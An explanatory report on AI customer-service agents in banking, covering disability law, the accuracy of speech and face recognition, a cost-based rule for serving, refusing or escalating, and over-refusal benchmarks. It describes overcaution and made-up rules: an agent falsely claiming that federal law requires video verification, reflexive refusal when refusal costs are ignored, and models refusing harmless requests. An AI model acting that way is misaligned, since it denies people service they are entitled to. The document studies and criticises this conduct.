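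A voice agent can easily break this rule. A relay call has long silences while the operator types, a voice that isn't the account holder's, and a third person on the line, all of which a fraud filter may treat as warning signs. The Justice Department noted a similar problem with older phone menus, which "can and often do disconnect" relay calls. Its comment, which Corada also reproduces, was about public bodies. The National Association of the Deaf (NAD, 2020) adds that a business may not make relay callers sign a third-party authorisation form first. That is an advocacy group's reading, but it follows naturally from the rule, since hearing callers sign no such form.

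The duty to modify policies matters most for an agent with rigid instructions. Federal regulations, as published in the eCFR, require a business to make reasonable modifications when a disabled person needs them to get the service, unless it can show that they would "fundamentally alter" what it offers. In *PGA Tour v. Martin* (2001), the Supreme Court held that a golf tour had to let a player with a circulatory disorder ride in a cart, although its rules required everyone to walk. The Court asked whether the change was reasonable, whether this player needed it and whether it would alter the nature of the competition. An agent that tells every customer "this policy applies to everyone" does not consider those questions.

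A business can also refuse to provide a communication aid that would be an undue burden, meaning significant difficulty or expense given its resources. Even then, it must offer another aid that avoids the burden, if one exists. A three-person lender could probably refuse to build its own speech recogniser, but a national bank would struggle to argue that a ten-minute call with an employee is an undue burden.

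### Why California's damages matter

A customer who sues under Title III can get a court order and attorney's fees, but no damages. If the company repairs its agent early in the case, she may get nothing. The Attorney General can seek damages for victims and civil penalties of more than $100,000 for a first violation, but private plaintiffs bring far more of these cases. Under federal law alone, a company could reasonably expect to pay little for an inaccessible agent until someone complained.

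California's Unruh Civil Rights Act changes that calculation by treating every ADA violation as a violation of state law and setting minimum damages of $4,000 per offence, plus attorney's fees. The customer doesn't have to prove financial loss, or intent if her claim rests on the ADA. A bank whose face check unlawfully shuts out 300 blind Californians could owe them at least $1.2 million, and the total has no cap like ECOA's $500,000 limit on punitive damages in class actions.

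A disabled customer may be able to sue without having applied for the service. In *White v. Square* (2019), a bankruptcy lawyer had visited a payment company's website, read that its terms excluded his profession and left. California's Supreme Court held that someone who visits a site intending to use its services, and encounters terms that exclude him, can sue under the Unruh Act without signing up. California law is therefore unusually relevant to customers whom an agent turns away before they apply, a group that ECOA mostly does not protect.

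### Websites and online-only businesses

Congress wrote the ADA's list of businesses before online shopping existed, and federal appeals courts disagree on whether a "place of public accommodation" has to be a physical place. The First Circuit held in 1994 that it doesn't, and the Seventh Circuit has suggested the same. The Third, Sixth and Ninth Circuits require a physical place or a connection to one. In *Robles v. Domino's Pizza* (2019), the Ninth Circuit let a blind man sue over Domino's website and app because customers used them to order from its restaurants. The Eleventh Circuit took a narrower view in a 2021 case about a supermarket's website, but later vacated its decision because the case had become moot.

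A bank with branches should therefore assume that the ADA covers its chat agent almost everywhere. An online-only lender can argue that the ADA doesn't cover it, which is a good defence in San Francisco but a poor one in Boston. The same defence weakens a customer's claim under California law, because a state appeals court held in *Martinez v. Cot'n Wash* (2022) that the ADA doesn't cover purely online retailers. Their customers must therefore prove intentional discrimination.

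No federal regulation specifies what makes a private business's website accessible, and Palamountain (2026) describes the government's work on one as "paused indefinitely". The federal rule for state and local governments adopts version 2.1 of the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines, an international standard that generally requires a site with a time limit to let users switch it off, adjust it or extend it. The chat that closed after five minutes would probably fail this requirement.

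Four days before the first deadline for governments to comply, the Department of Justice's *Extension of Compliance Dates for Nondiscrimination on the Basis of Disability* (2026) pushed it back a year. Governments serving 50,000 people or more now have until April 26, 2027, and smaller ones and special districts have until April 26, 2028. The department said it had overestimated the staff and technology that governments had. Disability groups had opposed any delay, arguing that the rule was already a compromise reached after 14 years. The requirements haven't changed, and they cover content that a government provides through contractors, which should include a chat agent that a city rents from a vendor.

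### How well voice agents understand impaired speech

*Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech* (Alsayegh and Masood, 2025) tested eight commercial services on 732 recordings of eight people with dysarthria, a condition in which weak or poorly controlled muscles make speech unclear. The error rate was the number of words a system got wrong, left out or added, as a share of the words spoken. For mild dysarthria, the leading systems had error rates of 1% to 2%, about as good as for typical speech. The best system's rate was 17.7% for moderate dysarthria and 51.8% for severe dysarthria. At 51.8%, a transcript of the twelve-word request "I want to move four hundred dollars to my savings account today" would contain about six errors.

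Only four of the speakers had severe dysarthria, but larger studies also find high error rates. Moure, Pokel and colleagues (2026), in *When Audio-Language Models Fail to Leverage Multimodal Context for Dysarthric Speech Recognition*, tested 25 recent systems on 11,218 recordings. The best one got 13.4% of words wrong across all levels of severity. The researchers also told ten models the speaker's diagnosis and described the speech in clinical detail, which made almost no difference or made the transcripts worse. In follow-up tests on two of the models, a wrong description did about as much harm as a correct one. Asking a caller what condition he has therefore wouldn't help an agent that runs on an off-the-shelf model understand him, and many people would find the question intrusive.

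Training on impaired speech helps much more. In *Fine-Tuning a Transducer for Impaired Speech* (November 2026), Nguyen, Dinh and Phan further trained a public speech recogniser on about 950 hours of such recordings. They tested it on 124 new speakers, grouped by how badly a different recogniser had misheard them. On new sentences, the share of wrong characters fell from 51.9% to 30.6% in the most misheard group and from 2.4% to 1.9% in the least misheard group, though the latter difference could be chance.

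Similar models from the same team transcribed live speech on ordinary processors with a delay of about a second, so a large bank would find it hard to argue that better recognition is an undue burden. But with nearly a third of characters wrong, many callers would still need another way to reach the bank. Buyers should also ask which sentences a vendor used in its tests. The model's error rate for new speakers was 2.6% on sentences that had appeared in its training data and 6.4% on others, so a demonstration with stock phrases may make the system seem more accurate than it would be on real calls.

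Some agents also fail because they don't wait for the caller to finish speaking. *Full-Duplex-Bench-v3* (2026) tested voice agents on speech with hesitations and other disfluencies. GPT-Realtime interrupted users in 13.5% of turns, Grok in 25.5% and Ultravox in 47.9%. Some models also started looking things up or taking actions before the user had finished. People who stutter or who lose words because of dementia pause more than most callers. *Everything Counts* (2025) cites research by Addlesee and Eshghi in which short pauses mid-sentence often made a voice assistant start talking. *Aligning Stuttered-Speech Research with End-User Needs* (2026) reports that mainstream speech recognition performs poorly on stuttered speech, so callers who stutter may be misunderstood even when the agent lets them finish.

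For callers who can type, text often works better than voice. In *τ-Voice* (2026), a set of simulated customer service tasks, voice agents completed between 31% and 51% even with clean audio, while a leading text model completed 85%. Voice models have improved since that test in March, but a company that replaces its text chat with a voice agent may be removing the channel that worked best.

### How well face checks work for disabled customers

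A face check compares two pictures, often a selfie and the photo on an identity document, and accepts the customer if the pictures' similarity score exceeds a threshold. Many checks also test for "liveness" by asking the customer to blink, turn her head or follow instructions on the screen, to keep photographs and deepfakes from passing. Interface notes that people with Moebius syndrome, which paralyses facial muscles, may be unable to blink on request. According to the newsletter *The Faces Age Verification Cannot Read*, a check may also mistake motion blur from a tremor for attempted fraud.

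The clearest figures on banking come from *Biometrics* (Blanco-Gonzalo and colleagues, 2018), which reports a test of face and fingerprint checks in a mobile banking app by people with and without disabilities. Face verification failed 40% of the time for participants with visual disabilities on their first visit and 80% on their second, against about 25% for participants without disabilities. These figures leave out people who couldn't complete the check at all. Fingerprint checks on the first visit produced no errors in either group. Face recognition has improved a great deal since then, but a blind customer still can't see whether her face is in the frame.

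The choice of vendor also makes a large difference. In a US government test of five selfie checks on nearly 4,000 volunteers, one rejected 53.1% of genuine users, while two worked equally well for every demographic group, according to Biometric Update's *GSA equity test shows selfie biometrics effective*. The test was not specifically about disability.

People with Down syndrome face the opposite error, in which the system accepts the wrong person. *Testing the Performance of Face Recognition for People with Down Syndrome* (Rathgeb, Ibsen and colleagues, 2024) tested five recognition systems on YouTube pictures of 98 people with the condition. All five rated pairs of different people with Down syndrome as more similar than pairs of strangers in two comparison sets. To keep false matches to one in a thousand, one commercial system needed a similarity threshold of 0.81 for this group and 0.34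 for celebrity photos. A bank that uses the lower threshold for everyone makes it easier for a stranger to open or enter the account of someone with Down syndrome. If it raises the threshold, it should expect to reject more genuine customers. The study couldn't measure how many, because its pictures of each person came from a single video and looked unusually alike.

### A customer who can't complete a video check

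Suppose a blind woman applies online for an account at a bank with branches. The app asks her to photograph her state identity card and then turn her head towards a moving dot. She tells the chat agent that she is blind and asks for another method. It replies that federal law requires video verification.

That is false, because the customer identification rule allows checks without documents and mentions neither faces nor video. Its examples of acceptable evidence include a reporting agency's records, references from another bank and a financial statement. The video check comes from the bank's own procedures or its vendor's product, and the agent has mistaken it for a legal requirement.

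However, the agent can't invent a new method, because the bank has to follow its written procedures. An agent that accepts a photo of an electricity bill on its own initiative may break that rule. If the procedures allow only the video check, the bank has to add an alternative, and until it does, the agent should pass her to an employee with the authority to arrange one.

| Alternative | Identification rule | Access for this customer |
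|---|---|---|
| Comparing her details with a credit bureau or public database | Allowed | Needs no camera, but may fail if she has little credit history |
| A live call in which an employee tells her how to hold her card | Allowed, as a check of documents | Good, if she can get a call promptly |
| References from a bank where she already has an account | Allowed | Good, if the other bank answers promptly |
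| Showing her card at a branch | Allowed | Depends on the journey; weak as the only option if others finish online in minutes |
| Having a sighted relative operate the camera | May be allowed | Poor, because she has to share private details and rely on someone else |
| Opening the account without verification | Forbidden | Good, but wrongful service |

Any of the first three would probably satisfy both duties. The bank would still be offering an account to a customer whose identity it has verified, so the defence of fundamental alteration would fail. The ADA doesn't require the bank to drop verification altogether, because that would break another federal law.

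Oommen and Sharma (2026), in *Essential, Yet Overlooked*, found that depending on a helper, such as a relative, creates security risks of its own. They analysed 219 Reddit posts and interviewed 16 blind and low-vision people about identity checks for US government services. Many had to share sensitive information with helpers, or say it aloud in public offices. The study is qualitative and gives no failure rates. It also describes how the Social Security Administration removed phone verification for many services in early 2025, which left people to choose between an online check and an office visit while the agency was closing offices. After protests, the agency exempted applications for disability benefits and Medicare from the in-person requirement.

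The bank's best objection is that criminals also want to avoid the camera and could claim to be blind. Oommen and Sharma acknowledge this conflict, since agencies and companies adopted liveness checks largely to stop deepfakes. But the bank can make the alternative as strict as the video check, for instance by combining a database comparison with a code sent to an address it has confirmed. It should offer this route to anyone who asks, so that customers don't have to prove a disability and the agent doesn't have to judge who is telling the truth.

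*Failures in Face Recognition*, on Schneier on Security, quotes reports of people with facial differences who struggled to use financial services, and calls for easily accessible backup systems. A backup won't help the customer if the agent never mentions it, so the agent's instructions should list every approved method of verifying identity and tell it not to claim that the law requires any particular one.

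### The same customer in the EU and Britain

In the European Union, she could object to the check itself instead of asking for an exception. The European Accessibility Act, which has applied since June 28, 2025, covers consumer banking and online commerce, including businesses with no physical premises. It requires their identification methods, security features and payment services to be perceivable, operable, understandable and robust. Banks must also write their information in language no harder than upper-intermediate level, which an agent could easily exceed when explaining a refusal. Businesses can argue that complying would fundamentally alter their service or impose a disproportionate burden, but they must document their assessment. The Act exempts service companies with fewer than ten staff and an annual turnover or balance sheet of no more than €2 million. Some contracts made before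 the Act applied can continue unchanged until 2030. Each country sets its own penalties.

Britain's Equality Act 2010 requires service providers to make reasonable adjustments, at no charge to the customer, when a practice puts disabled people at a more than minor disadvantage. The duty is anticipatory, so a bank should have another method ready before a blind applicant asks for one. If the bank fails to do this, she can claim damages, which she could not do under the ADA, including for injury to her feelings.

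### Banks that block customers' own AI agents

Banks have also begun to limit what customers can do through their own AI agents. *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026) reports that the two banks joined JPMorgan Chase in setting such limits in October 2026. Citi doesn't let these agents log in or make transactions, although customers can still give some outside services read-only access to their data. Bank of America says its limits will stay until it has worked out who is liable for payments that an AI authorises, and it wants a human to approve money leaving an account. *Some Canadian banks blocking personal AI agents amid security concerns* (BNN Bloomberg, 2026) describes similar moves by some of Canada's largest banks.

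These customers keep their accounts and lose only one way of using them, so the restriction is milder than most refusals. Liability for a mistaken payment is also a real problem. But the banks also have a commercial motive, since US lenders have told regulators that AI agents could move idle deposits into products that pay more interest. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* expect these agents to test the limits of consumer protection law and lead to litigation.

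## A decision rule for serving, refusing, asking or escalating

An AI agent might break the law by serving a customer or by refusing her. Whether the law forbids the service is rarely certain, so the agent has to compare how likely each mistake is and how much harm it would do. Statisticians and engineers have worked on such choices for decades, and the basic rule takes only a few lines of algebra.

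### The threshold between serving and refusing

Let p be the probability that the law forbids serving this customer, S the cost of wrongful service and R the cost of wrongful refusal. If the agent serves her, it makes a mistake with probability p, so serving costs pS on average. If it refuses her, it makes a mistake with probability 1 − p, so refusing costs (1 − p)R on average. Serving is the cheaper choice when

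pS < (1 − p)R, or equivalently p < R/(R + S).

The agent should serve a customer if the chance that she is a forbidden customer is below R/(R + S), where R is the cost of wrongly refusing a customer and S is the cost of wrongly serving one. If R is $1,000 and S is $9,000, this threshold is 10%. At a chance of 6%, serving her costs $540 on average and refusing her costs $940. For a loan, serving her may only mean letting her apply, since the lender can still turn her down for a sound reason.

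If R is 0, the threshold is also 0, and the agent should refuse anyone it has the slightest doubt about. Reflexive refusal follows logically from that assumption, so better reasoning won't correct it unless someone also gives the agent a realistic R. Often R is missing. A deployer's instructions may list everything the agent must not do without mentioning the cost of turning a customer away. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) point out in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* that no action is justified when the costs are not stated.

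*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gave the rule its standard form in machine learning and applied it to credit card purchases. In its example, a bank that approves a fraudulent purchase loses the whole amount, and one that approves a legitimate purchase earns 2% of it. Refusing a legitimate purchase costs $20 because it annoys the customer, while refusing a fraudulent one is worth $20 because it may prevent further fraud. With these figures, the bank should refuse a $100 purchase once the chance of fraud exceeds about 15%, and a $1,000 purchase once it exceeds about 4%, so many of the purchases it refuses will be legitimate. Because the costs depend on the transaction, an agent shouldn't use the same threshold for a $50 refund and a $50,000 transfer.

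Elkan also warns against measuring costs from different starting points. A bank might count the $400 profit it loses by refusing a good customer as a cost of refusing, and again as a gain from serving her, which would make R $400 too high. To avoid this, S should measure how much worse serving is than refusing when the law forbids service, and R should measure how much worse refusing is than serving when the customer is entitled to service.

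### What belongs in the two costs

S includes penalties, legal fees and the harm that wrongful service does to other people, such as what a sanctioned group does with the money. R includes the harm to the refused customer, who may have to borrow at a higher rate or go a week without an account for her wages. It also includes any damages, fees and penalties the company pays, which vary greatly between cases about credit, bank accounts and disability. Much of the harm from a refusal falls on the customer, so a company that counts only its own losses will set R too low.

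A company would normally multiply each penalty by the chance of having to pay it. Suppose a wrongful refusal could cost a lender $10,000 in damages and fees, and 4% of wrongly refused customers sue and win. The lender's expected liability is then $400 per wrongful refusal. If its agent refuses people softly, perhaps only 0.4% ever work out what happened, and the expected liability falls to $40. With S at $9,000, a lender that counts nothing else would lower its threshold from 4.3% to 0.4%, so its agent would refuse more people because hardly anyone notices the refusals.

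The lender can avoid this by counting the customer's own harm in full, even if she never learns that the refusal was wrongful, and by using the same R for every form of refusal. If her harm is $600, R is $1,000 whether she gets an explicit no or an article on building good credit. Harm from wrongful service also belongs in S in full, because money that reaches a sanctioned group does the same damage even if nobody detects the payment. Discounting penalties is more reasonable, because legislators may set them above the harm to make up for violations they expect to miss. Adding the full penalty to the full harm could therefore count part of the harm twice.

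An agent following one faulty policy can repeat the same mistake thousands of times. Some sanctions programmes allow people to send money to relatives in a sanctioned country, subject to restrictions. Suppose 5,000 customers want to do this, and the bank estimates a 10% chance that the restrictions prohibit it from handling the transfers. If it serves them all and is wrong, it commits 5,000 violations, which at $9,000 each would cost $45 million. Sending each customer to a reviewer at $300 would cost $1.5 million. But all 5,000 cases depend on one legal question, which a specialist lawyer would answer for $20,000, or $4 per customer. An agent that keeps running into the same question should therefore report it to someone who can settle the policy.

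### When to escalate

*On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) works out when a pattern recognition system should decline to answer. Engineers call this the reject option, although the system rejects the question, not a customer. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the rule for a choice between two answers when both errors are equally bad. If abstaining is 0.2 times as bad as an error, the system should abstain whenever the probability of either answer is between 0.2 and 0.8. It doesn't need to distinguish a probability of 0.88 from one of 0.96, because it would give the same answer in both cases.

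For a customer agent, the two errors have different costs. Let e be the cost of escalation, including the reviewer's time and the customer's wait. Escalating is cheaper than serving when e < pS, and cheaper than refusing when e < (1 − p)R. The agent should therefore escalate when p lies between

e/S and 1 − e/R.

This range exists only if e is below RS/(R + S). With S at $9,000 and R at $1,000, that limit is $900, the average cost of either serving or refusing at the 0.10 threshold, where the choice is hardest. If escalation costs $300, the agent should serve when the probability that serving is wrong is below about 0.03, refuse when it is above 0.70, and escalate otherwise.

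In the earlier example, the law barred the lender from serving two of the fifty refused customers, so p is 0.04 for each customer. If the other 48 were entitled to service, refusing all fifty costs $48,000 and serving them all costs $18,000. Escalating them all costs $15,000. An agent that assumes R is 0 would never escalate, because the limit on e would also be 0 and any review costs more than that.

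If S rises tenfold to $90,000, the lower end of the escalation range falls from 3.3% to 0.33%, but the upper end stays at 70%. So if reviewers are available, a compliance department that faces a larger penalty for wrongful service should have its agent escalate more cases rather than refuse more people.

In *CATWAY*, Derner (2026) found the same pattern in a rule for robots that can carry out an instruction, ask about it or refuse it. Derner set the penalty for carrying out an unsafe instruction at 20, for refusing a clear one at 4 and for asking about a clear one at 1. Raising the penalty for unsafe actions makes the robot ask more often but never refuse more often. In tests with three small language models, the rule allowed none of 142 unsafe instructions to be carried out. On household tasks, its average penalty was 0.28 per instruction, against 0.57 to 0.83 for the three main alternatives.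 In two settings for which Derner had not fitted the rule, its penalty was significantly lower in half of the comparisons and never significantly higher.

The escalation formula assumes that reviewers are always right. If they get 5% of cases wrong in each direction, the range shrinks from 3.3%–70% to about 4%–46%. The upper end moves further because the expected harm from a mistaken approval is so high when serving the customer is probably forbidden. Reviewers may also struggle with the same cases as the agent. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) tested a small coding model that could pass tasks to a larger one. The larger model solved 81% of all tasks but only 54 (56%) of the 97 that the small model had failed.

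Escalation also becomes harder to justify as more customers need it. *Learning with Rejection* gives the example of routing a call to a customer representative, which is often more acceptable than making an error. But if an agent escalates 250 customers a day and the staff can review 200, the backlog after 30 days is 1,500 files, and a new customer waits more than a week. The company has to include that wait in e or hire more reviewers.

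### When to ask another question

Asking the customer a question may be less burdensome than escalating, if the answer could change the decision. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives a way to calculate what a question is worth. The agent works out the value of its best choice now, then the value of its best choice after each possible answer. It averages the latter values, weighted by how likely each answer is, and subtracts the value of its best choice now. The agent should ask only if the result exceeds the burden of asking.

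Suppose p is 10% and the agent could ask for a document that 90% of lawful customers can produce but only 20% of forbidden ones can. If the customer produces it, p falls to 2.4% and the agent serves her. If she doesn't, p rises to 47% and the agent escalates. Before counting the cost of asking, the average cost is $231, compared with $300 for escalating immediately, so asking is worth $69. The agent should therefore ask if doing so costs $20 in the customer's time and the risk that she gives up, but escalate immediately if it costs $100. If there were no reviewers to escalate to, asking would be worth $630.

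If the answer could only move p from 10% to 5% or 20%, the agent would escalate either way, so the question would have no value even though it would reduce the agent's uncertainty. This is a precise form of the rough test for soft refusals, which is whether any answer could change what the agent does next. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) criticises the common practice of asking questions until uncertainty falls below a fixed level. In simulated household tasks, agents that weighed the value of each question satisfied users' preferences 13% to 15% better than agents trained to ask for clarification, and asked a fifth as many questions. Dong and colleagues' method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives in 18 of 20 conditions, in tasks that included medical diagnosis and flight booking.

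Shaikh's Bayesian self-escalation method is for agents that gather evidence as they work. After each step, the agent updates the probability that it will succeed on its own and decides whether to hand over to a helper. At the last step, it should hand over if that probability is below q − g/L, where q is the chance that the helper succeeds, g is the loss from handing over and L is the loss from a wrong result. In Shaikh's simulation, q is 0.9, g is 0.15 and L is 1, so the threshold is 0.75.

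Earlier in the task, it can be better to wait, because the next step may settle the matter without a handover. A policy that ignored this possibility handed over 68% of the simulated tasks and got 93.4% of the results right. A policy that took it into account handed over only 40% and got 96.0% right, at a lower cost. On real coding tasks, a simpler rule with a fixed threshold raised the success rate from 62% to 75% with about the same amount of computing as the small model alone.

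In the simulation, the penalty for each step of waiting was only 0.2% of the penalty for a wrong result. Delay does far more harm to a real customer, and a US lender has only 30 days to decide on a completed loan application. If an application is incomplete, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau says in its official commentary that the lender should contact the applicant promptly. It adds that the lender may require a new application if she replies after the deadline set in the lender's written request.

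The cost of a question therefore depends on when the agent asks it. Suppose the agent in the earlier example asks for the document 27 days after the application was completed, and there is a 40% chance that the answer will come too late. If it did, the lender would refuse the applicant by default. With p at 0.10 and R at $1,000, the risk of wrongly refusing her adds $360 to the cost of a question worth $69. Asking on day 2 might have been worthwhile.

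### Where the probability comes from

The rule needs an accurate estimate of p, and a model trained on an artificial mix of cases can get p badly wrong. Suppose half the customers in the training data were forbidden, but the true share is two in a thousand. Elkan shows how to correct for this if the training data and the real customers differ only in that share. If the model gives a customer a 90% chance of being forbidden, the odds are 9 to 1. Multiplying those odds by 2/998 gives a corrected probability of about 1.8%, so the agent should serve a customer it would probably have refused.

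Developers can't see the probabilities of many language models, so they often run the same question several times and count the answers. If all ten answers are that service is lawful, some doubt should remain, but it isn't obvious how much. A traditional formula adds one imaginary answer of each kind, which gives a probability of 1/12, or 8.3%, that service is forbidden. That is above the 3.3% at which escalation starts, so with ten runs the agent would send even the clearest cases for review. Even if every answer agreed, it would need 29 runs to serve a customer without review.

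This happened in two of the six model set-ups that Derner tested, where a rule based only on such votes carried out none of the clear instructions. Derner's full method avoided the problem by combining the votes with the model's ratings of how ambiguous, infeasible and risky each instruction was, and fitting the combination to 432 labelled examples. More votes alone might not have helped, because repeated runs of one model tend to make the same mistakes.

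Confident mistakes are the most dangerous. When Shaikh made 30% of the failing tasks in the simulation look like successes, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%, and the agent asked for help less often. No threshold can fix this, because the agent's estimates don't show which cases are risky. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors.

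An agent can also meet a customer unlike anyone in its training data. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) separates such novel cases from ambiguous ones, in which the facts fit both answers. If an agent has never seen a refugee travel document, its estimate of 1% for the holder is unreliable, and it should escalate. But people with unusual papers, names or ways of speaking will then wait more often than others. Once a reviewer has dealt with a document, the company should add it to the agent's instructions so that the next holder gets ordinary treatment.

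Better evidence can reduce both wrongful denial and wrongful service, whereas moving the threshold reduces one by increasing the other. *Can LLMs Improve Sanctions Screening in the Financial System?* (Allen and Hatfield, 2025) compared language models with the fuzzy matching software that flags names resembling those on a sanctions list. On average, the language models produced 92% fewer false alerts than the best such software and detected 11% more true matches. A bank that now pays reviewers $300 to clear each of 1,000 false alerts could save $276,000 with the same reduction.

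### Prohibitions are not prices

The formula allows a violation if the benefit to the company is large enough. Suppose refusing a wealthy client would cost a bank $100,000, S is $9,000 and no reviewer is available. The threshold is then 0.92, so under the formula, the bank should serve a client who is 90% likely to be under sanctions. No sanctions officer would accept that, and raising S doesn't fix the problem, because it reappears when refusing a client would cost the bank more.

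The agent should therefore remove the options that the law forbids before it weighs wrongful denial against wrongful service. If the bank has confirmed a sanctions match and no licence or exemption applies, the agent may not serve the customer, whatever the value of R. The agent must also rule out soft refusal, refusing a loan applicant without the required notice, and giving a false reason because the true one is awkward.

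The law also limits which facts the agent may use. A lender can't use an applicant's religion to estimate p, even if the data show a correlation. Under the commentary on Regulation B, a lender may not refuse credit because an applicant comes from a particular country, but it may take into account a law that restricts dealings with that country's citizens.

Banks have to weigh probabilities even when applying a prohibition, because p is almost never exactly 0 and a bank that accepted no risk would have no customers. OFAC accepts this in guidance updated on September 9, 2026. It notes that many potential matches are false positives and tells companies to compare the full listing with what they know about the customer. A company may proceed if it can "reasonably determine the match is not valid". In a separate answer, OFAC (2015) recommended that companies discuss an inexact match with it before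 blocking a transaction. The 2026 guidance adds that OFAC does not confirm whether a match is true or false, so a bank can't pass the decision to the agency.

OFAC (2014) also declined to recommend a match threshold for its own search tool and told users to base one on their risk assessments. A cap on p, say 5%, would be a sensible addition to the cost formula. Above the cap, the agent would never serve anyone on its own authority, however large R is. Derner tested a similar cap as one variant of the robot rule. The cap would stop the agent from serving the wealthy client, and the formula would still apply to the many customers whose p is below it.

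### A different threshold for each group

The same threshold can produce different results for different groups. Suppose screening software compares names in Latin letters, and Arabic names match the list by accident more often because they can be spelled several ways in that alphabet. Two lawful customers each have a true p of 2%, but the software gives the one with an Arabic name 5%. If the escalation threshold is 3.3%, the agent makes that customer wait and serves the other immediately.

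*Multiple Reject Thresholds* sets separate thresholds for different classes of data and reports better results than Chow's rule on satellite and aerial images. A lender that used a similar method, setting a higher threshold for customers with Arabic names to cancel out the error, would come close to two examples of disparate treatment in the commentary on Regulation B. In one, a lender demands more documents from a minority applicant than from a similar nonminority applicant. In the other, a lender relaxes its standards for a nonminority applicant only. Disparate treatment is illegal "whether or not it results from a conscious intent to discriminate", so a lender can't rely on its good intentions. It may use age in a sound scoring system, as long as it doesn't count old age against anyone, but it may not use any other prohibited basis.

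In those examples, minority applicants get worse treatment, and a lender that adjusts a threshold in their favour could say it is only correcting a measurement error. But the lender would still be choosing the threshold by national origin, and a court might well reject the argument. Correcting the estimates separately for each ethnic group has the same weakness.

Removing the cause of the error is safer. The bank can use software that handles different spellings properly, or have the agent compare dates of birth for everyone whose name triggers an alert. Both customers are then near 2% under the same rule. Offering a blind applicant another way to prove her identity, as the ADA can require, doesn't raise this problem, because it changes how she supplies the evidence but not the threshold for accepting her.

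### When the costs are uncertain

Nobody knows S and R precisely, and both can change with the government, as R did for US banks during the campaign against debanking. A company can therefore run the rule with several values and see which decisions change. In this table, S is $9,000 and escalation costs $300.

| Chance that the law forbids service | R = $100 | R = $1,000 | R = $10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
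| 0.5% | Serve | Serve | Serve |
| 2% | Refuse | Serve | Serve |
| 10% | Refuse | Escalate | Escalate |
| 50% | Refuse | Escalate | Escalate |
| 80% | Refuse | Refuse | Escalate |
| 99% | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |

Raising R from $1,000 to $10,000 changes the outcome only for customers between 70% and 97%, who get a review instead of a refusal. The agent would still treat most customers the same way. The difference between $100 and $1,000 matters much more, because at $100 escalation is never worthwhile and the agent refuses everyone above 1.1%. A company therefore needs to know whether a wrongful refusal costs more than a review, but it doesn't need an exact figure for R.

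Derner and Shaikh both keep the probability estimate separate from the costs, so the costs can change without retraining. A bank that does the same can update R in one place when a regulation changes. Ordinary software can then do the arithmetic, so the bank doesn't have to rely on the language model to apply the costs correctly.

### The procedure applied to one customer

Luis Moreno, a nurse, applies online for a checking account at a US bank. His first and last names match an entry on OFAC's list. The entry gives his year of birth but no exact date, and lists a birthplace abroad. The bank has set S at $9,000, R at $1,000 and e at $300.

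1. **Remove forbidden options and facts.** The bank hasn't confirmed a match, so the law neither requires it to freeze his money nor forbids the account. The agent may use the details in the listing but not Moreno's accent or apparent ethnicity. It may not let the chat go quiet and hope that he leaves.
2. **Estimate the probability.** The bank's records show that one in twenty alerts this close turns out to be a true match, so p is 5%. If the alert were of a kind the bank had never seen, the agent would escalate now.
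3. **Compare the costs.** Serving him costs $450 on average, refusing him $950 and escalating $300. If the bank had never set one of the costs, the agent would also escalate.
4. **Check whether a question is worthwhile.** The agent could ask for a passport or birth certificate, as it would for anyone with a similar alert. Suppose such a document would show a different birthplace for 96% of people who aren't on the list, and for 5% of those who are, because some would forge it. If Moreno's birthplace differs, p falls to about 0.3% and the agent can open the account. If it matches, or he sends nothing, p rises to 56% and the agent escalates. The average cost is about $48, plus $40 for his time and the risk that he gives up, so asking is much cheaper than escalating immediately.
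5. **Ask, with a deadline and an alternative.** The agent tells Moreno that his name resembles one on a sanctions list, says which documents would help and asks for one by Friday. It offers him a call with an employee if he can't upload a file. If he doesn't reply, a reviewer gets the case on Monday.
6. **Act and keep a record.** Moreno uploads a birth certificate from Ohio. The agent opens the account and records the alert, the document and the comparison, because OFAC expects companies to keep the steps and information behind each decision. If the birthplace had matched, a reviewer would have compared the remaining details. On confirming the match, the bank would have had to freeze any deposit and report it to OFAC.

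## How language models refuse in practice

The agent that opened Luis Moreno's account weighed a probability against three costs. A language model without such a procedure responds to the wording of the conversation. Since 2023, researchers have measured how often models refuse requests they should fulfil, which is known as over-refusal. Most of the tests use general questions rather than account applications, so they are better evidence of what triggers a refusal than of how many bank customers would be refused.

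### Harmless requests that sound dangerous

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 safe questions that resemble unsafe ones, such as "Where can I buy a can of coke?" With Meta's original instructions, Llama 2 fully refused 38% of them and partly refused another 22%. Without those instructions, it fully refused 14%. OpenAI's GPT-4 fully refused 6.4%, mostly questions about the private details of fictional characters. Röttger and colleagues blamed "lexical overfitting", meaning that the models reacted to words such as "kill" even where the rest of the sentence made them harmless.

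A deployer's instructions can also make a model refuse more often. When Röttger and colleagues added a safety instruction to a Mistral model, its full refusal rate rose from 0.8% to 9.6%. They counted a reply that only suggested an alternative as a full refusal, so their figures include some soft refusals.

*OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) tested 32 models on a much larger scale. It used one language model to rewrite harmful requests into 80,000 harmless ones, and three others to vote on whether they were safe. Anthropic's Claude 2.1 refused 73% of these requests, and an early version of GPT-3.5 refused 49%. These rates don't apply to ordinary conversations, because Cui and colleagues designed the prompts to provoke refusals and note that everyday prompts rarely do.

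Newer models generally refused less than their predecessors, but not in every family. In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) found that needless refusals of prompts about demographic groups rose from 6.6% in Llama-2-7B to 8.6% in Llama-3.1-8B. A company that upgrades its agent's model shouldn't assume the new one refuses less.

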